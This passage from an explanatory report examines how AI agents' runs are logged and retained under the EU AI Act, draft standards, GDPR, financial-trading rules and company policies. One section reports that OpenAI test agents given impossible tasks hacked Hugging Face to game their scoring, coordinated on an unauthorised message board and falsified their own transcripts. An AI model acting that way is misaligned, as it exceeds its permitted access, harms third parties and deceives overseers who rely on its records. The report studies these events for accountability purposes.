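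Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it to the authorities, or less if the provider establishes a likely link to its system sooner. The limit is ten days if someone dies and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is part of a widespread infringement.

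The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule comes closer than any other in the Act to preserving an agent for a rerun. A provider that replaced the model as soon as it received a complaint could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. But the rule doesn't require the provider to keep the old version indefinitely, and it can't restore inputs that nobody recorded. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the rules that define them apply.

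The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, is a separate, voluntary code for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the models many agents use. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale harm. After a serious incident, a signatory must document the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs and other factors that contributed to them. It must keep this material for at least five years.

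That is much closer to what someone investigating a particular run would want than anything in Article 12. But the company can only describe inputs it still has, and the Code does not require it to save every run in case one leads to an incident. The Code would not cover the 90-euro complaint.

### The standards meant to fill in the detail

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), following the Code of Practice does not give a provider this presumption.

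*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two standards that deal with logging. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis. The European prEN 18229-1 builds on it, relates it to the Act and is meant to provide the presumption of conformity.

The November 2025 draft of the international standard, listed as iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, makes risk the main criterion for what to log. A company has to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to record. The draft then describes three groups of triggers, the occurrences that can lead to a log entry:

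| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | What it could be for a hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software error, unusual input, possible attack, user request and its outcome | A CV contains hidden text telling the model to recommend the candidate |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, input outside the intended domain, model drift | The agent's scores for one age group fall over three months |
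| Human oversight | Intervention or audit by a person | A recruiter overrules a rejection |

Some of these would produce useful evidence for a replay. The draft also lists three possible sources of information: communication between users and the system, communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. For an agent, these are roughly the principal's messages, the tool calls and the memory.

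But the draft says only that the sources "can" include these. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, log entries *should* have a timestamp and, where feasible, follow the order of the events. Logging *can* include checking that nobody has tampered with the log. The company *shall* identify its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity and confidentiality. A separate clause divides the information in an entry into required and recommended items.

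The provider must also justify its choices in the technical documentation by explaining its criteria for selecting events, any limits due to storage or privacy, and what the system does if something fails, such as when the log's memory fills up. This could be very useful to an investigator who finds an empty field, because it may show whether the provider meant to record that information.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 12 more closely. It groups events by the Act's purposes, with separate sections for hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. It links its general requirements to levels of traceability and covers how to continually reassess which events to log. Other sections cover retention, log protection and remote biometric identification. VDE, a German association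 of electrical engineers, notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. A new model would be a change inside the system, and a price increase by Merchant B would be a change in an agent's surroundings.

Neither standard can yet give providers a presumption of conformity. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft. DIN, the German standards body, now refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence*, which suggests that the international text is finished. DIN still lists the European version as a final draft, and the iTeh Standards catalogue gives 14 June 2027 as its publication date.

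The other standard is further behind. Its draft went out for comments and a vote on 28 May 2026, and that stage ended on 27 July, according to the Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026). By October, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

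If the June 2027 date holds, companies will have less than six months between the publication of one logging standard and the start of the logging duty. Many will have to design their logs before the standard is published, using drafts that could still change.

### The legal minimum and the needs of a replay

The next table compares what a replay needs with what Article 12 names. The last column shows where another rule or one of the draft standards might help.

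| A replay needs | Does Article 12 name it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and scaffold, and settings | No | Technical documentation, though it may not show which version handled a run |
| Full context at each model call | No | Parts of it may be relevant to risk or monitoring |
| Stored memory at the time | No | Stored data is a possible source in the ISO/IEC draft |
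| Tool calls with raw results | No | Components and external data are possible sources in the ISO/IEC draft |
| Reasoning trace | No | Nothing specific |
| Failed attempts | No | Software errors are a trigger in the ISO/IEC draft |
| Approvals, with the text shown | Only who verified a biometric match | Human oversight is a trigger in the ISO/IEC draft |
| Time and order of events | Only the start and end of biometric use | The ISO/IEC draft recommends timestamps and correct order |
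| Protection against later changes | No | Both drafts deal with protecting logs |
| Access to the same model | No | The limit on altering a system after a serious incident |

Even where the answer is "no", a provider may sometimes have to record the item. If the provider of a hiring agent knows that its model sometimes misreads career breaks, the CV text is relevant to a risk to fundamental rights, so the system must be able to record it. A regulator could also argue that an agent that takes forty steps to reach a decision is not traceable if its log contains only the final score. That seems a reasonable reading of "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it remains uncertain until a regulator or a court adopts it.

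Suppose a provider reads the rule narrowly. For each applicant, its agent logs the time, an applicant number, the region, a score, any software error and the name of the recruiter who confirmed the result. A rejected applicant suspects that the agent treated two years of parental leave as unemployment. The log shows a score of 41 and a recruiter's confirmation four seconds later. The timing is valuable evidence because it suggests that the recruiter did not really review the decision. The same can happen in credit scoring, where datenschutz notizen recommends using logs to detect reviewers who approve everything automatically.

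However, the log can't show whether the model received the sentence about parental leave. The scaffold may have cut it off, or the model may have processed it and given it no weight. Playback is impossible because the log contains neither the model's answers nor the tools' results. For a rerun, the investigator would have to find the original CV, guess what other information the agent had gathered and hope that the same model was still available. The investigator can do only the simplest kind of replay, which is to read the log.

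Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-proof or to let anyone fully reconstruct a decision, though people sometimes describe it that way. It doesn't mention hash chains, signatures, timestamps from outside services or any other protection against changes. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. One could argue that this extends to the logs, but it would still not stop a company from rewriting its own logs. A company that deliberately falsified a log would probably break other rules, such as those on giving authorities correct information, but the falsification might be hard to detect.

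Sharif's proposed log format goes further than Article 12 of the Act by requiring high-risk systems to write a record before every payment. Companies may have good reasons to adopt measures like this, for example to defend themselves in a dispute, but a vendor that sells them as a legal obligation overstates the law.

### Is the open wording a mistake?

The Act's high-risk category includes exam-marking software, lift controls and systems that help judges research the law. Compulsory log fields that suited a shopping or hiring agent, such as its system prompt, would make little sense for lift controls. Article 12 instead ties the logs to each system's purpose, so a provider can record sensor readings for one product and human decisions for another.

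A fixed list would also go out of date. If the legislators had written one for language models in 2024, it might well have included temperature, a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts. The iTeh Standards draft says in its introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is in use, and that this can change over time. It also warns that logging adds costs and can slow a system down.

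The cost argument is weak for many agents. If each run produced 240 KB of text, as estimated earlier for the laptop purchase, an employer that used an agent for 100,000 job applications would need to store about 24 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Screenshots would take far more space, and someone has to secure and maintain the archive, but an employer with the money to process that many applications could cover these costs too.

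Privacy is a better reason to limit what is logged. Those 24 GB would contain the career histories of 100,000 people, perhaps with details of their health and families. Most of them will never complain, but a leak could harm any of them. A rule that required logging the complete context of every run would create such an archive at every large employer.

The main problem with the open wording is that it lets the provider decide which events are relevant, and the provider may later be the one at fault. Even an honest provider will choose events according to the risks it foresees. If it never considered that the agent might misread parental leave, it may not have recorded the text that would reveal the error. A log based on expected risks is likely to be least complete for incidents nobody foresaw, which is where a full record is most useful.

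Leaving the detail to standards also makes it harder for outsiders to influence or even follow the decisions. Job applicants, for example, have a strong interest in what a hiring agent records, but few of them will read a draft standard. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address the transparency of how these standards are developed.

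The biometric rules show that the Act can combine a general duty with a short list of required records for one kind of system. A similar list for agents that make decisions about people could include the exact model version, the context of the final decision (with any tool results) and the text that any human reviewer saw. Companies could keep these records and discard the rest of the run sooner. An investigator could then rerun the final decision, which matters most, if the model still existed, but could not replay every run from the beginning.

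Adding such a list to Article 12 would require another amendment. It would be quicker to use the guidance that the Commission must issue on applying the Act. Under the Omnibus, this guidance covers the requirements for high-risk systems and deployers' duties. The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Guidance cannot add new duties, but the Commission could use it to explain what "traceability" means for a system that takes forty steps to reach a decision.

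## Who should keep agent records, and who should see them?

Under the AI Act, the companies that provide or deploy high-risk agents keep those agents' logs. The Act's logging rules don't cover other agents, such as the one that bought the laptop. Companies understand their own logs best, but they may have to pay if the logs reveal a fault.

Chan and colleagues treat this as a problem of visibility, meaning information about who uses agents, where, how and why. Some harms are hard to notice without it. If an agent screens job applicants, interviews them and later rates the people it hired, a bias could persist for years and become clear only when someone compares many companies. Other harms come from agents reacting to one another, as automated trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

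Chan and colleagues' proposal combines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers link an action to an agent, monitoring checks actions as the agent takes them, and logs preserve inputs and outputs for later. Each can collect more or less information, and they would consider the most intrusive versions mainly for high-risk agents. They don't recommend adopting any of these measures immediately, because they think the feasibility and side effects need more research.

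### Monitoring without a log

A monitoring program checks an action, allows or flags it, and can then discard the data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message instantly without anyone keeping a chat history. In the laptop purchase, a monitor could compare the price of 1,140 euros with the limit of 1,200, allow the payment and store nothing.

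This appeals to customers who don't want a deployer to keep their trade secrets. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models without logging if software checked for abuse in real time. "No logging" could still mean that logs were kept briefly and then deleted. Google's version kept them for 72 hours.

Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending limits, forbidden tools and bans on sending out sensitive data. A monitor can also combine information about several agents, so it could flag possible collusion if many sellers' agents raise their prices together. It could also pause an unusually large purchase until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

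But replay needs a log even if monitoring works perfectly, because a monitor can catch only problems that are detectable at the time. A payment 60 euros below the limit looks normal. When the buyer learns weeks later that merchant B had a lower price, an investigator needs the list of offers and the model's context, which a monitor that stores nothing has already discarded.

Monitoring many agents also requires automation, because people can't keep up. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors, but warns that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that the damage could be greater if people rely on them. Stored logs would at least let someone check later what the monitors missed.

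### The possible record-keepers

| Record-keeper | What it can see | What it might want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | All the agent's inputs and outputs, its memory and the scaffold | Faults, or payments from merchants |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own service and its replies | Errors, or different prices for different customers |
| Compute provider | Who uses how much computing power, and perhaps what for | Weak security |
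| User | Their own instructions, approvals and the result | That they approved the purchase they now dispute |

The *deployer* can keep the most complete log because it runs the agent, but it also has the most to hide. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly favour their developers, as large online platforms sometimes favour their own products. Kolt similarly notes that an agent with no interests of its own may still fail to serve its user, because a company built it for profit. If merchant A paid the deployer a commission, the evidence might be one line in the system prompt, which only the deployer has.

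*Tool providers* have good reasons to keep logs anyway, such as improving their services and preventing abuse. But merchant B would have only a record of the agent's visit to its page, and couldn't tell why the agent left.

A *compute provider* supplies the machines the agent runs on. It is well placed to notice someone running thousands of agents, but it couldn't tell from resource use alone which laptop one of them bought.

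The deployer may also get its model from another company, which then receives every prompt. In principle, comparing that company's copy with the deployer's log could show whether the deployer edited the log after a complaint. However, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that application developers and their users often expect privacy from the company hosting the model. A promise not to store prompts protects that privacy, but it also removes an independent check on the deployer.

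The user has the strongest claim to the record but usually sees the least of it. The deployer could send the user a signed copy of the log after each purchase, so that neither could change it unnoticed. But deployers would probably object to revealing their system prompts, and many users would lose the file, so giving the copy to an auditor may be more practical.

### How much each party should see

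Other people will need parts of the log, no matter who keeps it. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to limit their access. The first is to limit *granularity*, the amount of detail. Records can be identifiable, de-identified (without names and other direct identifiers) or aggregated into statistics. The second is to limit *quantity*, the number of records someone may use. They may get all of them, only those that match an approved search, or only particular records requested for a compelling reason.

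Here is how one could apply this to the shopping agent:

| Who asks, and why | Granularity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, about the 90 euros | Identifiable | One run |
| Merchant A, about a disputed payment | Identifiable | The approval and payment records of one order |
| A consumer authority, about hidden favouritism | De-identified | Laptop purchases in which the agent passed over a cheaper offer |
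| A statistics office, about the use of agents | Aggregated | Totals from all runs |

Chan and colleagues propose giving each party only the information it needs for a legitimate purpose. An investigator who wanted identifiable records of particular users would have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. Regulators may sometimes need identities more routinely. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, collects them for traders above a certain size so it can add up each trader's positions across several brokers.

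A replay needs few records, but they must be detailed. The person investigating the laptop purchase needs the original context, including personal details, but only from one run. Someone looking for favouritism needs thousands of runs in less detail. If both had the same access, at least one of them would have too much or too little.

The minimum set of records to release is hard to define before an investigation, because nobody yet knows which record contains the explanation. If the deployer decides, it may release too little. An adjudicator could release the offers and the final context first, then the stored memory if those didn't explain the purchase.

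Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts as a possible safeguard, though they don't give a detailed design. In a data trust, users or representatives accountable to them decide how others may use the data. A trust for users of the shopping agent could hold a copy of their logs and decide whether to grant the consumer authority's request. The deployer could then neither refuse the request nor quietly delete the evidence. But someone would have to pay for the trust and secure its archive, and its representatives would need enough expertise to judge technical requests.

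### Surveillance and concentration of power

If people delegate much of their lives to agents, records about the agents become records about the people. Chan and colleagues think agents may even be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a deployer. A government that wanted to know what someone bought, read and booked might need to approach only one company. Compute providers pose a similar danger because so few are large that monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

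Requiring records can also strengthen the companies that keep them. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to accept whatever those deployers log, even if it is excessive, or do without the services. They might also have to use an agent that works badly in their language.

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks:

- Start with voluntary standards, to learn where the measures are useful.
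- Require identifiers only for tools with serious risks, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens.
- Focus on businesses' use of agents before personal use.
- Let people get identifiers free of charge, as website owners get security certificates from the non-profit Let's Encrypt.
- Take missing records into account when deciding who is liable for harm, instead of shutting out agents that lack them.

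The focus on business use would protect privacy, but it would leave out the laptop's buyer. A reasonable compromise would be to let consumers choose whether the deployer keeps a full log, and to warn them that a complaint may be impossible to investigate without one.

### When users run agents themselves

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run an agent on it, in which case no deployer has a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could identify very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of visibility measures. Tool providers could refuse requests from agents without identifiers. But an agent can use a website the way a person does, and requiring visitors to prove that they are human raises privacy problems.

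Stein and colleagues distinguish between rented and private machines. When a user rents a server, the host still receives and processes usage data. But if thousands of people run agents on their own computers, each one is a small host, and collecting data from them all would be difficult.

A self-run agent could be the best kind for replaying a single purchase, because the user can keep the weights, the scaffold, the settings and every context, and nobody can withdraw the model. A technically skilled buyer could test the choice between A and B more thoroughly than most companies' customers could. But the buyer would also control all the evidence, so merchant A would have little reason to trust a log without an outside timestamp. And if the buyer never switched logging on, nobody could recover the missing records later.

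### What governments could collect

Stein and colleagues want governments to monitor AI after its release by linking data that different companies hold. The data would cover which industries build models into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Suppose rejected applicants at twenty companies complain of discrimination. If usage data showed that all twenty companies used the same CV-screening system, the government could investigate that system first.

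They suggest starting with simple figures such as the number of users, use by industry and region, the purposes of requests and how often applications use tools. This has precedents in the UK, where payment companies already send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics and a 2017 law lets that office require businesses to answer its surveys. Voluntary reporting is more flexible, but the companies that volunteer may not be typical.

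Stein and colleagues acknowledge that such figures can expose users' private data or reveal market opportunities to competitors. Industry-funded monitoring can also be poor. They warn against addressing the commercial risk by promising companies complete confidentiality, because this has led to conflicts between business interests and public safety in other industries.

These statistics could help a regulator decide which runs to replay, but to replay them it would need the full logs and preferably the model. Kolt notes that outsiders have little information about how the leading companies design and test their systems. He sees promise in proposals to give outside auditors more access to the models, including their code and training data.

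### What securities trading already requires

Investors have long let brokers make decisions for them, and regulators require records of those decisions. Under *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a broker must record every order, even if it never leads to a trade. The record must include the terms and any changes to them, the account, when the order arrived, when the broker passed it on, the price of any trade and the people responsible. If the broker chose the trade under discretionary authority, the broker must record that too.

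A companion rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms to keep these order records, the documents that gave them discretion over an account, and business communications for at least three years. Firms must keep the daily record of purchases and sales for at least six years.

An electronic system must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing a record, or log every change and deletion with its time so that the original can be recreated. The firm must have a backup or similar protection and produce records immediately when regulators ask. A senior officer or an unaffiliated outside party must promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to.

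The firm remains responsible for its records even when they are on another company's servers. A company that keeps records for a broker must acknowledge that they belong to the broker and promise not to obstruct regulators' access. A similar rule for AI agents could stop a deployer from blaming its cloud provider for a missing log.

The US rule also deals with a small version of the problem of reruns. Brokers can either keep the reports they use to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts for eighteen months or produce them again on request. If the computer system has changed and can no longer produce a report in its original form, the broker may run the old data through the new system, but must explain each change that affected the result. If no version of the report can be reproduced, the broker must supply the parameters it originally used. A deployer that reran a purchase on a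 newer model could reasonably have to explain how the changes to the system affected the result.

EU rules go further for automated trading. ESMA's *Article 25 Obligation to maintain records* reproduces the general duty to keep data on all orders and transactions for five years. High-frequency traders, whose programs place orders at very high speed, must also keep a chronological record of every order, cancellation and quotation, according to *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. *High-frequency algorithmic trading technique and final provisions* specifies that they must record each order's details immediately after submitting it and keep those details for five years.

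The European Commission explains that firms report transactions to regulators by the end of the next working day but hand over their order records only on request. Trading venues, such as stock exchanges, must keep their own order data for at least five years. A later amendment, as published by Better Regulation, allows authorities to request that data on an ongoing basis.

| Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period | Who can demand it |
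|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers | Every order, with times, account and people responsible | 3 years | The Securities and Exchange Commission, state regulators and self-regulatory bodies |
| US brokers | Daily record of purchases and sales | 6 years | The same regulators |
| EU investment firms | Data on all orders and transactions | 5 years | The national authority |
| EU high-frequency traders | Every order, cancellation and quotation in sequence | 5 years | The national authority |
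| EU trading venues | All orders advertised through their systems | 5 years | The national authority, if necessary continuously |

In February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change to an algorithm, and remain fully responsible for algorithms they get from others. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that the briefing isn't binding. The underlying rules don't explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessments how AI influences their algorithms.

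Much of this could work for AI agents. Brokers record all orders because nobody knows in advance which ones a customer will dispute. Marking discretionary orders in an agent's log would show whether the buyer picked merchant A or left the choice to the agent. With a dated list of changes to the model and scaffold, an investigator would know which version to rerun.

Other parts would be harder to transfer. An order consists of a few standard fields, while an agent's context is long, unstructured and often private. Trading records are good for establishing who ordered what and when, but don't contain everything that influenced the decision. Trading venues also keep the competing orders, so an authority can see what else was on offer at the time. These rules don't apply to online shops, so merchant B could delete its old prices. Brokers are also registered businesses that regulators can inspect,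 unlike a person running an agent at home.

US guidance on agents is at a much earlier stage. NIST's project on agent identities and logs was still a concept paper in February 2026.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the investigation had to rely on records. OpenAI brought in outside organisations for different parts of the investigation. OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to validate its account of what the models did on the affected networks, while the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour.

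Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs with full reasoning traces. They could also question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but had no direct access to the company's systems.

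Wijk and colleagues used these records to establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The reasoning traces suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

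Having two sets of records let the investigators check whether the transcripts were complete. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the transcripts covered a little over 90% of it.

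The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts, wrongly believing that the scoring software would read them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had falsified. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The tampering is a strong argument for using a recorder that the agent can't access.

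The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

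OpenAI also determined what the investigators could examine. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether similar incidents had happened. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but the investigators could not pursue this.

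OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to say whether any removal mattered, and they noted one removal, of information about how the main model was trained.

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. Some of these were duplicates. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. A US broker has to give regulators the records they request, but the investigators depended on OpenAI to invite them back.

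The investigators could not rerun most of the agents because about 95% used an internal research model that they couldn't query. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised this limit and the apparent lack of experiments in which the investigators removed one factor at a time. With access to the model, the investigators could have restored an agent's context just before it joined the attack, removed the other agents' messages and counted how often it still joined.

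## How long should records be kept when the law also demands deletion?

The outside investigators at OpenAI had transcripts to read partly because they started work within weeks of the attack. People often discover harm much later. The laptop's buyer complained weeks after the purchase, and a rejected job applicant may suspect discrimination only after talking to other applicants. Anyone who might have to investigate therefore wants companies to keep logs for a long time. But these logs can contain home addresses, health problems and private messages, and EU law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

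An investigator may also need logs of earlier runs. In the invented log of the laptop purchase, the agent's memory contained a note that merchant B had delivered late, which an earlier run had saved in March. That run may have misread a complaint about a different shop. If it took place on 20 March and the deployer deletes logs after 30 days, the evidence of any mistake would have been gone on 19 April, 17 days before the agent bought the laptop. Evidence can also be lost when one agent takes over another's unfinished work, because the second agent's log may start with a summary that nobody can check once the first agent's log is deleted.

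Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if someone needs to investigate further. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start when incidents are more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases through a user's accounts. They do not say how long either period should be.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose complaints arrive after 45 days on average, and the chance that one takes longer than t days is e^(−t/45). A deployer that keeps every log for T days will still have the log for this share of complaints:

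1 − e^(−T/45).

That is 49% for 30 days, 86% for 90 days and 98% for 180 days. With a million purchases a day, going from 90 to 180 days means holding 180 million logs instead of 90 million to cover another 12% of complaints. The 45-day figure is made up, and the formula suits complaints about prices better than complaints about bias in hiring, which could go unnoticed for years.

### What data-protection law requires

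The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, sets no general retention period. Its principle of *data minimisation* allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. *Storage limitation* allows it to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Keeping data because it might be useful one day is a poor purpose. Handling complaints about purchases is a much better one, but the company still has to explain why it needs the data for two years rather than three months.

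Different parts of a log can justify different retention periods. The model version and merchant B's price reveal almost nothing about the buyer, while the delivery address and the stored memory may reveal a lot. The log can also contain other people's data. If the agent searched the buyer's email for an old receipt, it may have copied a friend's message into its context, and the GDPR protects the friend too.

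People can ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. But the company can keep data that it must keep by law or needs for legal claims. A buyer who disputes a purchase therefore can't make the deployer destroy the evidence it needs to defend itself.

The laptop's buyer can also have the company keep data it would otherwise delete, if they need the data for a legal claim. This is part of the GDPR's right to restriction of processing. It may be the most useful part of the GDPR for the buyer, but only if they use it before the log is deleted.

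The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, but the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces does not specify when that exception applies. The GDPR allows companies to keep data when they have a legal duty to do so, so a company that must log an event can normally keep the entry for six months even if the person concerned objects.

The legal position is less certain for records that Article 12 does not clearly require. An employer that saves every applicant's full CV as the model received it can't justify this just by citing the AI Act. It has to show that it needs the CVs, and an employer may log less to avoid having to do so. The vague wording of Article 12 therefore discourages the fuller logs needed for a replay.

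The shopping agent is subject to the GDPR's limits but not to the six-month minimum, so the deployer may have to delete the log of the laptop purchase.

### Asking for one's own record

The GDPR also gives people the right to access their personal data. The company must normally provide a free copy within a month, or within three months for complex requests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can mean handing over extracts from documents or databases.

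The laptop's buyer could expect to receive their request, the approval, the payment record and the note about merchant B. They could also argue that they are owed any part of the reasoning trace that discusses their preferences. The system prompt, the scaffold's code and the temperature are not about the buyer, and the company could claim that the first two are trade secrets. The list of offers is a borderline case because B's price is a fact about a laptop, but the offers an agent compared for a particular person arguably also concern that person.

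Such a copy might show that the agent had a reason to avoid B, but it would not be enough to rerun the choice.

The right of access also covers only data that the company still has. If the buyer asks on 16 May, ten days after the purchase, the reply is due by 16 June, but a log kept for 30 days is deleted on 5 June. The buyer should therefore use the same message to ask the company to preserve the log. Exporting the data soon after the purchase is even safer. *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's guide to privacy in its web browser, advises users to export any chats they need before deleting them.

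### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Many of the periods these companies publish are deadlines for deletion. A promise to delete a record "within 30 days" protects privacy, but it does not guarantee that the record will still exist on day 29.

ChatGPT keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

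Deleting a chat doesn't delete everything that came from it. Files the user saved separately remain. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for another 30 days. An agent could therefore act on a remembered preference after the conversation it came from has been deleted.

OpenAI had a longer deletion deadline for ChatGPT agent, a product that could use websites on a user's behalf and that the company has since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the service kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, then removed the chats and screenshots from its systems within 90 days. The screenshots would have been good evidence of what the agent saw, but the service took none while the user controlled the browser, for example to enter a password. This was a sensible protection,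 but it left a gap in the record, sometimes just before a payment.

Business customers got less detail. OpenAI's compliance logs for them included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, its requests to apps or its reasoning. OpenAI says these logs last only 30 days unless the customer keeps downloading them. A company that used the agent to buy fifty laptops could have shown what its employee asked for, but not how the agent chose the merchant.

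The successor for browsing is a cloud browser inside ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives no separate retention period and refers users to their general data settings for information from the websites the agent visits. The agent is designed to ask for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment, so the saved conversation should at least contain the approval. Even when the agent runs on the user's own computer, OpenAI may still store messages and task context in the cloud, according to its *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

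In Atlas, a strict privacy rule can remove the evidence behind a memory. If users switch on browser memories, OpenAI summarises the pages they visit and uses the summaries to update what ChatGPT remembers about them. It deletes the page contents immediately after summarising them and the summaries within seven days. If a memory wrongly recorded that merchant B delivers late, an investigator could read the memory but not check it against the page.

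Different terms apply to companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can get *zero data retention*, which excludes their content from these logs. OpenAI's interface for running agents is not eligible for zero data retention, because it stores the agent's state until the customer deletes it. Outside tools also keep whatever the agent sends them, under their own policies. A deployer with a zero-retention contract can still keep its own full log.

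When business customers delete chats, Anthropic removes them from its storage within 30 days. AiNews reports that Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations for five years if the user allows training on them and applies a 30-day policy if not. When its automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of its usage rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

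Both companies also want to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days and then deletes them, with rare exceptions such as flagged content. Its staff can't read them by default, and a tamper-proof log records all human access.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that mandatory retention can conflict with customers' security obligations. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI still reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it keeps images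 that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

### The laptop purchase after 10 days, 60 days and 8 months

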